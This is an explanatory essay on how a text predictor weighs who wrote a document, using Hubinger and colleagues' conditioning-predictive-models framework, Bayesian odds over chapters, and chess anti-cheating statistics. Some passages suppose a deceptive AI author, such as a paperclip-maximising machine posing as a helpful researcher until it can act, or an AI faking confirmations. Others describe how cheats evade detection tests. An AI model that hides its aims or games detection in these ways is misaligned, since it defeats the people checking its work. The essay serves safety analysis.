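# Outputs That Are Humanly Achievable in Each Part but Implausible as a Whole

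## Why a predictor's output depends on who it thinks the author is

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In pre-training, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its internal numbers to give more probability to the token that actually followed. To generate text, they pick a token according to the model's probabilities, add it to the end, and repeat. Commercial systems go through much more training after this, but prediction is still the base. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes the field's other methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very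 large body of data.

Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which nobody can continue reliably without knowing how to multiply. In another example, a story has Linda ask her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A good continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants, and on the story's implicit author, who might be writing a tragedy or a farce.

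That last dependence is the one that matters here. Take a page that begins "For a child with a high fever". In a hospital manual, a dose probably comes next. In a household book from 1790 it might be a remedy made from bark, and in a novel somebody sits up all night by the bed. A predictor with only those few words to go on has to divide its probability among all of these. Call each candidate explanation of who or what wrote a document an author hypothesis: one person, a team, an AI, a person using an AI. An ideal predictor would then compute

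P(next words | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next words | text, author)

where the sum runs over the author hypotheses. The first factor is the probability of an author given everything in the text so far, and the second is the probability of the next words if that author is the right one. With invented numbers: suppose the fever page has an 80% chance of coming from a modern manual, which goes on to mention paracetamol 60% of the time, and a 20% chance of coming from the 1790 book, which never does. Paracetamol should then get 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Add one antique spelling to the page and the figure collapses, though nothing about fevers has changed.

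This sum describes what a very good predictor's output would look like. Nobody programs it into a language model, and how closely real models match it is an empirical question.

### The world behind the text

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed this idea at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* to work out how people could get useful work from a powerful predictor without being harmed by it. They start from an imaginary model that forecasts what a security camera will show. The camera covers only part of a room, and a thief may be standing just out of shot, so a good forecast requires some estimate of hidden states of the world, meaning things the camera doesn't record. For a language model, they treat the "camera" as the whole process by which something happens, somebody writes about it, the writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes and filters it into training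 data. The hidden states then include who wrote a page and when. They think it implausible that a capable model represents only the writer, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate environment in some detail and distant things more coarsely.

Conditioning a predictor means giving it some text or other observation and taking its prediction of what follows, given that the observation occurred. The everyday example is a prompt, which the model continues as though those words had appeared in its training data. An observation supports inferences about the past as well as the future. For example, if somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

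A predictor's inferences also depend on the information it already has. Suppose Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might put most of its probability on him returning to family. One trained on enough text to indicate that he grew up there might favour an earthquake as the explanation.

In one small demonstration, a few words about the source changed the output substantially. The researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model's continuation began with a regretful statement that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable guess about what an article with that title would contain. The researchers then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to a research organisation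 that works on alignment. This time the model announced a full solution and outlined one. The researchers could not tell whether this was the best attempt the model could have made, and adding the prefix did not seem to have the same effect on an older model that had only been through pre-training.

### Observations, never facts

Whatever a user supplies reaches the predictor as an observation. In the camera story, one can condition on the camera showing a diamond in the vault but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have put a screen in front of the lens. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional, and it is the only kind available. The same limit applies to documents. If a user opens a document with the sentence "A human being wrote every word of this," the predictor conditions on the existence of a document that opens that way, which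 could come from an honest human or from another source.

Better observations can make the model less likely to predict an AI author. If developers label their training texts with dates and web addresses, a user can ask for a page from a named site in a given year, though somebody could fake the labels. A user can also supply news reports of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, which makes AI authors rarer in the world the model predicts. Neither method reduces the probability of an AI author to zero.

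*Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post that responded to a question from Hubinger, shows how observations sort one author from another, and where they fail to. Its prompt introduces Alice, who declares herself the world's best alignment researcher and wants to help. Suppose the model, writing as Alice, does well on a set of research tasks. At least three authors fit:

- a brilliant and helpful researcher
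- a machine that wants to fill the world with paperclips and is playing along until it can
- an overconfident human who got lucky

Adding 132 correct mathematical proofs to the prompt makes the lucky human much less likely, but not the machine, which could have written the proofs as easily as the researcher could. In the post's example of an Alice who surpasses the best humans, she solves 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers confirm the solutions. But a machine that had already taken over the world could have arranged those confirmations. The post suggests asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently, which would settle whether the proofs are right but not who Alice is. Past a certain level of skill, evidence that an author is skilled starts to become less useful as evidence that the author is human.

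### An article by "an AI writer"

In one transcript in the 2023 paper, a predictor apparently draws this sort of conclusion about its own text. The model was text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3.5, set to always choose the most probable token. Under the title "The future of AI", it produced a bland article about job losses, possible misuse and the importance of staying informed. The words "This article was written by" followed the article, and the model completed them with "an AI writer".

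Hubinger and colleagues took this to mean that, by the end of the article, the model put most of its probability on an AI author. Each token that a model generates joins the text on which it conditions the next one, so its own article had become evidence about who was writing. When they put the phrase directly under the title, before any article existed, the model answered "Sophia". Something about the finished article therefore seems to have shifted the answer, though they allow that the phrase's position could have done so, if such a line appears that late only in AI-written articles.

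They also cautioned that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. The result held up when they repeated it the same day, but later attempts gave different outputs, presumably because the model had changed. A single article about AI is weak evidence for any general claim, so the transcript is best read as an early illustration.

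The worry about fine-tuning applies well beyond this transcript, because nearly every model people use has been fine-tuned. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings of its answers remains a predictor, with a particular condition built in. They worried that it might instead become an agent pursuing high ratings, in which case none of their reasoning about authors would apply. Three years later, Marks and colleagues defended a view similar to the first, that further training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the model continues to predict, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is. Current models can at least recognise authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that the newest models, when asked, can tell from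 a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it, and can often name the human.

### Predicting only humans

Two trends make an AI author a better guess each year. The first is that AIs write a growing share of the text on the internet. The second is that as AIs improve, exceptional quality starts to suggest an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second trend with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the likeliest explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. In 2022, the same moves, if strong enough, almost certainly came from a machine, because by then machines could play that well.

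They propose steering the model away from AI authors altogether, since an AI author's aims may conflict with the reader's, and conditioning it to predict the most useful things that humans would write. A model that merely imitates people has no obvious way to surpass them, but a predictor can estimate what people would produce in circumstances that have never occurred. For example, even a model of one researcher could be conditioned on that researcher being well rested and in a good mood every day, and a long run of someone's best days might be very useful.

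There is still a limit to what a predictor will attribute to human authors. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human" and set it at whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. If a prompt asks for something beyond any conceivable human society, the predictor will almost certainly predict an AI, because a human author is no longer plausible. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this stops their approach from scaling to arbitrarily capable models. They hoped that the first models powerful enough to transform the world could do what was needed without exceeding the limit.

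Outputs below the max-human level are not necessarily safe, because that level describes what people could do, while a predictor estimates what probably happened. By their own account, the trouble can begin as soon as a request goes beyond what humans are likely to produce by default, since other explanations for the output can then become more likely than a human author. For example, strong human players could have played the chess game, but in 2022 a predictor should still judge that a machine probably played it.

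Hubinger and colleagues also advise users to "ask for less". Describing a more impressive document raises the probability of an AI author, whether or not the model can write anything that impressive. If it can't, the user takes on extra risk without getting better output. They suggest listing conditions that grow steadily less likely, measuring the quality of the output at each step, and stopping when quality stops improving. By this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad title to give any model that can't produce one. They admit that asking for too much often does draw out a model's best work, but it takes more risk than necessary.

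### A limit on the whole document

All this advice depends on judging whether humans would plausibly have written the requested document, and the natural way to judge a long document is piece by piece. Suppose someone wants a handbook with ten chapters, on contract law, heart surgery, bridge design, soil chemistry, Arabic poetry, beekeeping, marine insurance, organ building, volcanology and the history of coinage. They want specialists in each field to find its chapter expert, and they want the whole book to read as the work of one writer and contain almost no errors.

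Someone vetting this request chapter by chapter will find nothing wrong. Heart surgeons write about heart surgery, organ builders write about organs, and the other eight subjects have their own experts. Each chapter has part-level plausibility, meaning that, taken alone, it could have been written by a human. But the predictor conditions on the book, so its hypotheses about the author have to explain the ten kinds of expertise, the single voice and the scarcity of mistakes together. That can be very hard even when each is easy to explain separately. When the model reaches volcanology, the text it is continuing already includes eight other expert chapters in the same voice.

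Humans could still have written the handbook. A rich publisher could hire ten specialists and a gifted editor and give them five years, which may well put the handbook within the max-human level. But publishers seldom do this, and editors who rewrite ten specialists into one voice tend to introduce errors of their own. An AI that can write one chapter to this standard can quite possibly write the other nine. The predictor therefore has to judge whether any person or team could have produced all the pieces together and, if so, how often people do this compared with the alternatives.

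## How plausible parts add up to an implausible whole

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this judgement into arithmetic. Start with only two author hypotheses for the ten-chapter handbook: one human wrote all of it, or an AI did. (A team of specialists is a better rival to the AI than any single human, but two hypotheses are enough to show how the sum works.) The prior odds are the relative probability of the two before anybody opens the book. Reading the book multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is if an AI wrote it than if one human did:

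P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = P(AI) / P(human) × P(text | AI) / P(text | human)

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after reading.

The probability of a whole book is the probability of chapter 1, times the probability of chapter 2 given chapter 1, times the probability of chapter 3 given both, and so on. This holds for either author, so the likelihood ratio breaks up in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

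log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(chapter i | earlier chapters, AI) / P(chapter i | earlier chapters, human) ]

Each chapter contributes one term. The term is positive if the AI was more likely than the human to produce that chapter, given the earlier ones, and negative if the human was more likely. Even if every term is small and every chapter is well within human reach, the odds can end up overwhelmingly in favour of an AI, provided most of the terms are positive.

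### Ten chapters by one author

To put invented numbers on the handbook example, suppose that a document with its opening is 1,000 times as likely to come from a single human as from an AI. Suppose also that an AI has a 0.5 chance of writing a chapter that specialists find expert, whatever the subject, and a single human has a 0.05 chance. Each expert chapter then multiplies the odds in favour of an AI by 0.5/0.05, or 10. The base-10 logarithm of those odds starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each expert chapter.

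After the chapter on contract law, the odds that an AI is the author are 1 to 100, so the author is still almost certainly human. The heart surgery chapter makes the odds 1 to 10, and the bridge design chapter makes them even. After six chapters the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of an AI, and after all ten they are 10 million to 1.

Ten reviewers each read one expert chapter of a book and never compare notes. Each starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 that the author is an AI and, after reading the chapter, correctly reports that the author is human by 100 to 1. An editor would make a serious mistake by treating these ten reports as unanimous agreement that a human wrote the book. All ten reports include the same starting odds, which should count only once, while the evidence from all ten chapters should count.

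If a human has a 0.05 chance of writing an expert chapter, that chapter is plausible on its own. It is still evidence of AI authorship, because the AI's chance is 0.5, ten times higher. If the human's chance were also 0.5, the ratio for each chapter would be 1, and even a thousand expert chapters would not change the odds.

The prior has a fairly small effect. Each tenfold increase in the share of AI authors among such documents lowers the number of chapters needed for even odds by one, so the first such increase would lower it from three to two.

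### When the author turns out to be a polymath

The figure of 10 million to 1 is right only if the human's chance of writing each expert chapter stays at 0.05, but the chance would rise as the expert chapters accumulated. Most people who can write about contract law can't write about heart surgery. If a human has written expert chapters on contract law, heart surgery and bridge design, though, that human is probably a polymath, and the chance of an expert chapter on soil chemistry is well above 0.05, say 0.3.

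Each further chapter then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, instead of 10. After six chapters, the odds favor the AI by 4.6 to 1 rather than 1,000 to 1, and after all ten, by 36 to 1.

An invented population of authors shows where the rise comes from. Suppose one human author in a hundred is a polymath with a 0.3 chance of writing an expert chapter in any field, and the other 99 each have a chance slightly under 0.05. The average for the first chapter is 0.05. After three expert chapters, the probability that a human author is a polymath has risen from 1% to about 72%, because polymaths are much more likely to write all three. If every earlier chapter was expert, the chance that the next one is too rises from 0.05 for the first chapter to 0.06, 0.12, 0.23 and 0.29 for the next four, approaching 0.3. Because the rise starts with the second chapter, a human author is even more credible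 with this population, and after six expert chapters the odds favor the AI by only about 2 to 1.

The formula accounts for all of this because each term is conditional on the earlier chapters. It is a mistake to calculate each chapter's probability as if it stood alone and then multiply. For one human writing ten expert chapters, that gives 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Using 0.3 from the fourth chapter onwards gives about 1 in 37 million, which is still tiny but about 280,000 times larger.

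The estimate for an AI author should be updated in the same way. "An AI" could be a weak system or a strong one, and three expert chapters suggest a strong one. If the AI's chance of writing another expert chapter rises to 0.9, each new one multiplies the odds in favor of an AI author by 3, which restores some of that hypothesis's lead.

| Expert chapters so far | Human stays at 0.05, AI at 0.5 | Human rises to 0.3 after three chapters | Human rises to 0.3 and AI to 0.9 after three chapters |
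|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 3 | even | even | even |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 million to 1 | 36 to 1 | about 2,200 to 1 |

*Odds of an AI author to a single human author, on invented numbers.*

The number of chapters is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Ten expert chapters on ten knee operations would add little after the first, because a knee surgeon is the obvious author of them all. Expert chapters on unrelated fields can strengthen the case against a human author. Expertise takes years to acquire, and nobody can spend the same years on heart surgery and organ building, so a person who has already mastered three fields may find it harder to master a fourth. Which effect is stronger depends on how broad real people's expertise gets.

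### Improbable texts and informative ones

Any particular long text is extremely improbable. Suppose the handbook is 200,000 tokens long and someone who knew the author could guess each next token with a probability of one half, which would be high. The probability of that exact text would then be a decimal with about 60,000 zeros after the point. It would be tiny whether the author was a human or an AI. The probability that a human would write exactly this text can't identify the author on its own, because it is close to zero for every book, including those that humans certainly wrote. Only the ratio between that probability and the probability that an AI would write the same text is evidence of who wrote it.

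Suppose a document records rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th, and so on for a month. If rain and sun were equally likely each day, the chance of that exact record is about 1 in a billion. But every possible record was equally unlikely, and one of them had to occur, so the low probability alone doesn't call for a special explanation.

Suppose ten coins on a table all show heads. Ten fair tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing this row, the same as for a mixed row such as HTTHTHHHTT, but a person arranging the coins might well choose all heads. Say there was a 1% chance that somebody arranged them, and that an arranger picks all heads half the time and otherwise picks one of the other rows at random. All heads is then 512 times as probable from an arranger as from tossing, which changes the odds from 99 to 1 against an arranger to about 5 to 1 in favour. The mixed row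 is only about half as probable from an arranger as from tossing, so it counts slightly in favour of chance.

Weather can also be evidence of a purpose. A run of storms, each ordinary for the season, might keep voters at home in exactly the districts where turnout decides an election, and so bring in a government that regulates AI strictly. Someone might deliberately give a predictor this history to make it predict a world with less dangerous AI. But the storms fit a purpose, as the row of heads does, so the predictor might infer that a powerful AI was controlling the weather. Whether it should depends on the prior. Weather control is far rarer than people who arrange coins, so the inference would require a great many convenient storms.

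A predictor must make the same comparison when a human source is unlikely and so is every alternative. Hubinger and colleagues describe its task as weighing these improbabilities to find the most likely history that fits the observations. They also point out that the alternatives go beyond human and AI authors. A video that subtly violates the laws of physics may be from an animated film. If an observation is strange enough, the most likely explanation may be that somebody made it up as a prompt to see what a model would predict. So evidence against a single human author of the handbook supports the AI hypothesis only to the extent that an AI explains the book better than the remaining candidates do.

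### Measuring the inference in chess

Chess officials have to make this kind of inference with players' careers at stake, and have published numbers for it. The exceptionally strong game that was evidence of human players in 1990 and of a machine in 2022 is an extreme version of their problem. According to *Littlewood's Law* (2013), a blog post on chance and chess cheating, consumer hardware could play better than any human by 2013. The gap is now very large. In *Doing Science Faithfully*, Regan (2026) puts players of world-championship calibre at 2800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544.

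Chess cheats are usually club players or professionals who take some moves from an engine (a chess program) rather than play a whole game at a rating of 3544. A good human could have found each of the engine's moves, so an official has to decide whether one unaided person plausibly found all of them.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master at chess, developed the method for deciding this. It is the only method the International Chess Federation (FIDE) has approved, according to its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Regan calls the model deliberately simple, "basically just high school statistics", and compares it to an insurer judging a house's annual risk of flood or fire from its neighbourhood's risk rating.

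An engine first goes through the player's games and puts a value on the possible moves in each position. The model then turns those values into a probability for each move, given the player's rating. Call r the probability that an honest player with this rating chooses the engine's favourite move in a particular position. Adding up r over all the positions gives the expected number of matches with the engine, and Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the resulting score as

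z = (actual matches − Σ r) / √( Σ r(1 − r) )

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone usually moves the total. A z-score of 3 therefore means that the player's matches with the engine exceeded the expected number by three standard deviations. Regan also runs two similar tests, one on how often the player chose the engine's move or an equally good one, and one on how much value the player's weaker moves gave away. He combines the three results.

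Chess players are expected to match an engine's moves less often than most people would guess. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) reports that a player rated 2100 should match Stockfish 16 on about 50% of moves. The expected rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800.

If a 2100 player matches on 65 moves out of 100, where the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, z is 3. An honest player does at least that well about once in 741 tries. If the player keeps up the same 65% rate for 400 moves, that makes 260 matches where 200 are expected. The standard deviation is then 10, so z is 6, and an honest player does at least that well about once in a billion tries.

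The odds formula applies to the same example. Suppose a cheat who takes some moves from an engine matches it 65% of the time and an honest player matches it 50% of the time. Each match multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.65/0.5, or 1.3, and each miss multiplies them by 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. A single match or miss is weak evidence, but 65 matches and 35 misses together multiply the odds by nearly 100, and 260 matches and 140 misses multiply them by nearly 90 million.

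Evidence can build up unevenly. Turk and Polson follow one simulated cheat through a match, keeping a running score of the evidence that starts at 1. An honest player's score has at most a 1% chance of ever passing 100. The cheat's score fell in five of the first ten games. Two very suspicious games produced nearly all of the increase, and the score passed 100 in the tenth game.

### What counts as normal

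A high rate of matching a chess engine's moves is improbable for most players in most games, but on its own it can mean very little. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives the example of Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov, who shared first place at Montreal in 1979. Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of moves, the highest rate in the tournament, while Karpov matched on 49.9%, the lowest by more than two percentage points. Much of the difference came from the positions they faced, for which the model expected 56.8% from Tal and 51.0% from Karpov. A rule that punished any rate above a fixed threshold would therefore mainly have punished players with easy decisions.

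During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because more than 80% of his moves in the second game had matched those of the best engine at the time. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* recounts that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the matching moves were practically forced. Without them, Kramnik's rate was normal. Kramnik would have found the forced moves with or without an engine, so each of those matches has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

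Moves in a game also depend on one another, which raises the same difficulty as the polymath's chapters. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) illustrates this with 100 houses that each have a 10% chance of flooding, so that ten floods are expected. If the houses are far apart, many more than ten would be astonishing, but if they are all on one street, a single storm can flood them all. Regan likens chess decisions to houses spaced several kilometres apart, because the dependence between moves fades quickly as a game goes on, and lowers the z-scores by 10 to 15% to allow for the dependence that remains.

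That correction is small compared with the one for the handbook, where dependence cut the odds after ten chapters from 10,000,000:1 to 36:1. The chess correction is smaller because the model already accounts for the player's skill through their rating, so a good move in round one gives little reason to expect a better one in round two. The handbook's author has no rating, so each expert chapter has to serve as evidence both of whether the author is human and of how gifted a human author would have to be.

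### From a z-score to a verdict

Among honest players, a z-score of 4 or more occurs once in 31,574 tries. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on the prior rate of cheating, so they are not simply 31,573 to 1. Regan (2020), in *The Doomsday Argument in Chess*, works through a slightly higher score, 4.265, which honest players reach about once in 100,000 tries. Estimates put cheating in face-to-face chess at between 1 player in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, 100,000 players would include about ten cheats, and Regan assumes for simplicity that they all score above 4.265. One honest player would also do so by luck. That makes eleven suspects, one of them innocent, so the odds of cheating are 10 to 1, well short of what the Court of Arbitration for Sport usually requires.

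The odds depend on the assumption that every cheat scores so high. If only one cheat in ten does, the 100,000 players yield one guilty suspect and one innocent one, and the odds are even. Regan argued in a 2022 talk that a less sensitive test leaves the odds unchanged, because the brilliant honest player would also be less likely to get the high score. That is hard to reconcile with the use of a z-score, because honest players reach a given z-score at a known, fixed rate.

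In Regan's 2020 calculation, a z-score of 5, which honest players reach about once in 3.5 million tries, raises the odds of cheating to about 350 to 1 with the same prior. Cheating is far more common online, so the prior is higher. With a prior of 1 in 100, a score of 4.265 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, a hundred times the odds for the same score in a tournament hall.

FIDE's regulations reflect these calculations. FIDE presumes cheating when a player's z-score is above 5.00 in face-to-face play or 4.25 online, and the player then has the burden of rebutting it. If there is other evidence against a player, a score of 2.50 or more can support it. In 2020, FIDE still required other evidence in every case.

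Officials also have to correct for how many players they screen. FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so with a threshold of 4.265 standard deviations, officials would condemn about one honest player a year. Regan considers that unacceptable, and thinks one such error every 20 to 30 years, at a threshold of 5, might be tolerable. Strange results do turn up in a pool of that size. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s scored only four points out of nine, but Regan's quick screening test, which uses broad averages and is not meant for verdicts, put the player five standard deviations above expectation.

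Screening more people means a fixed threshold will flag more honest ones, but if the prior is right, it doesn't change the odds that a particular suspect cheated. A predictor trying to work out who wrote one document needs only the odds, unless somebody picked the document because it was remarkable. If it was picked as the most astonishing book of the century, for instance, the predictor should compare it with the most astonishing book that a century of human authors would produce. Even a very rare polymath might then be a reasonable guess.

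A group of chess results can be clearly abnormal even when no single result is. Regan saw this in the early months of pandemic online chess. Honest play in a field of 1,000 players should produce one or two z-scores above 3, but Regan was seeing a couple of dozen between 3 and 4. Perhaps none of these scores was high enough to justify punishing the player, yet Regan could say with "astronomical confidence" that more than half of them came from unfair play.

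The method has had some success against cheats, though its successes don't show how many it misses. Time reports that the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 when confronted with Regan's data, and that an accomplice of another grandmaster, Sébastien Feller, also confessed, though Feller denied cheating.

### Where the total hides the pattern

Regan's z-score adjusts for the difficulty of each position but then combines the results into a single total. Turk and Polson object that this total doesn't show which moves were good. Honest players tend to make worse moves as positions get harder. A cheat who consults an engine only in the hardest positions plays best where a human would struggle. By playing a little carelessly elsewhere, the cheat can bring the total number of matches with the engine's moves back to normal and get the same z-score as an honest player.

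One proposed test is sensitive to the order of events, particularly whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions. In simulations, cheats played matches of 40 games, with 40 analysed moves in each. When a cheat used the engine for five or fewer moves per game, the test had essentially no chance of catching it. At eight moves it caught 15% of cheats, at twelve 79%, and at twenty all of them. The simulated players behave as the theory assumes, so these rates may overstate how well the test would work on real players.

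The same objection applies to documents. The handbook could have as many errors as a good human reference work and still be implausible as a whole, if the errors were all in easy passages and the difficult passages were flawless. An editor who only counted errors would miss this pattern, which is the most telling fact about the book. An ideal predictor could use it because it conditions on the full text.

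Very light assistance is harder still to detect, and it can raise a player's score substantially. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two copies of Stockfish against each other at a rating of 1500 and let a full-strength engine choose a move or two for White. White's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, was 0.51 without help, about 0.71 with one well-timed move and 0.82 with two. Most of the gain depended on timing, since one helped move at a random moment gave only 0.512 and five gave 0.585. Keren has not yet tested this on human players. If the result holds for them, a cheat could win most games against equal opponents with two engine moves per game, well below the five at which Turk and Polson's test has no power.

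A person who writes a book and asks an AI for help at only two or three crucial points would be similarly hard to identify. Nearly all the text would be the person's own, so it would be evidence for a human author. The calculation with only two hypotheses would then attribute none of the passages that made the book good to the AI.

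## Expert quality in many unrelated fields

The handbook calculation assumed that one human author in a hundred is a polymath with a 0.3 chance of writing an expert chapter in any field. Both figures are made up, and the result depends on them. Ten expert chapters credited to one author are strong evidence against a single human author if almost nobody can write at that level in so many fields, but merely unusual if such polymaths are fairly common.

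### How broad real people get

Everybody is born knowing nothing, however much humanity has learned. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that anyone who wants to add to a field must therefore first reach its frontier, which keeps moving away. Newcomers can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower slice of the field. Those who choose a narrower slice need colleagues who know the rest, so Jones expects teams to grow too.

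Jones tested this on inventors named on US patents from 1975 to 1999, using public records to find the birth dates of many of them. The age at first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade. Inventors became less likely to switch technological fields between patents, and the average number of inventors per patent grew by about 17% per decade.

Trends like these could have other causes, such as cheaper travel or more generous sharing of credit. So Jones also compared fields, tracing each patent's citations back through earlier patents to estimate how much knowledge lay behind it. In fields with more knowledge behind them, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they weren't older when they started. The theory predicts even the surprising result about age. People would avoid a field that required longer study for the same rewards, so those who enter a field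 with more to learn study a narrower part of it instead.

People who make great discoveries are also starting later. Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2005) that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and noted inventors made their great achievements rose by about six years over the twentieth century. By the end of the century, they began producing major ideas about eight years later than their predecessors had, and they didn't make up for this by being more productive later in life. If a field takes ten years to master, one person can master four in a forty-year career, but the handbook requires expertise in ten.

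Even *Against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post that disputes the theory, lists among the evidence for the theory that researchers and inventors contribute to several fields less often than they used to, and gain less by doing so. The cause of that decline hardly matters for judging authorship.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled about 48,000 papers from six fields, published between 2010 and 2025. Up to 2022, teams grew by about 37%, and the topics within a single paper moved slightly closer together. They also picked one established author at random from each of about 1,300 papers and examined that person's earlier publications. Individual breadth rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to distinguish from no change. Scientists seem to have coped with growing knowledge mainly by adding colleagues, without becoming much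 narrower or broader themselves.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports a faster change since 2022. It uses Shannon entropy to measure how widely scientists spread their papers over different fields, with zero meaning that somebody publishes in only one. The measure rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025, and more people published in both biomedical and technical fields, especially engineering. If it uses natural logarithms, those scores correspond to dividing papers evenly among 1.7 and 2.0 fields, still far fewer than ten.

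Nee and colleagues also saw individual breadth rise by 0.033 in 2023–2025. The rise was only about half as large when they looked at each person's ten latest works instead of the last five years, so some of it may come from people publishing more. Language models may also have helped people move into new fields, in which case the newest figures partly describe people using AIs. Nee and colleagues found no clear sign of this, since recent changes were not reliably larger in the subfields where AI use was highest.

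All of these figures probably overstate the range of individuals' expertise. A biologist named on an engineering paper may have supplied the cells while somebody else did the engineering.

Averages are also of little use for judging the rare people who matter most here. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) compares scientists by how quickly they enter new fields as they publish more papers. In one very broad career, ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields, compared with 1.7 times as many in a narrow one. The case for a human author of the handbook depends on people at the broad extreme, and none of these studies counts people who are expert in several distant fields, let alone ten. My invented figure of one in a hundred may well be far too high.

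### Summaries, judgement and discoveries

How much a chapter counts as evidence depends on the skills its author needed. In the handbook's chapter on marine insurance, a competent summary would explain general average, the rule that everyone with property on a ship shares the loss when the crew throws some cargo overboard to save the rest. A good encyclopaedist can learn that in an afternoon, and can learn a comparable amount about volcanology the next day.

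Specialist judgement is much harder to learn. It means deciding whether a particular shipowner's claim would succeed after a fire that the crew partly caused, or noticing which awkward fact a client has left out. Producing a result that no specialist knew before, such as a proof or a better way to price a risk, is harder still.

Competent summaries provide almost no evidence about whether an encyclopaedist or an AI wrote them, because both can produce them. If an encyclopaedist gets a chapter right 90% of the time and an AI 95%, each competent chapter multiplies the odds in favour of an AI by 1.06, and ten multiply them by 1.7. By contrast, ten chapters at a specialist's level multiplied the odds by about 36,000, even after allowing for polymaths.

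One person is more likely to have specialist judgement in ten fields if the fields overlap. Lawyers study contract law before they specialise in marine insurance, so one good lawyer could plausibly write both chapters. Soil chemistry and volcanology both draw on geochemistry. The handbook's ten subjects therefore require perhaps eight separate trainings.

New results in unrelated fields would be even more telling, since very few humans have produced them in more than two or three. A single AI model can now do this. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model, sold in two versions, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The proof was already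 known, but formalising it takes specialist skill, and people with that skill don't usually design circuits.

However, some new results are evidence against an AI having worked alone. A surgical trial needs patients, and someone has to collect volcanic samples on site. If the handbook contained such findings in several fields, a predictor should give more weight to the possibility that a team produced it.

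### An exam by a thousand specialists

Nobody is expert in a hundred fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions for testing AI models, covers more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions helped build it, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

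Contributors had to supply a short, unambiguous answer for each question and explain it in detail. To answer one question, a candidate has to know how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. To answer another, the candidate has to find the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, following recent research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew.

Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions from their own fields, scored them and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

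They also tried to remove questions that anyone could look up, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page from Scale Labs, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety. The team looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search engine, checked each by hand, and threw out those whose answers were easy to find on the web.

This process gives good reason to think that some human can answer each question, apart from any that contain mistakes, because somebody wrote down the answer and other people in the field accepted it. But the reviewers worked in their own fields, and nobody had to show that the person who could answer the hummingbird question could also answer the Hebrew one.

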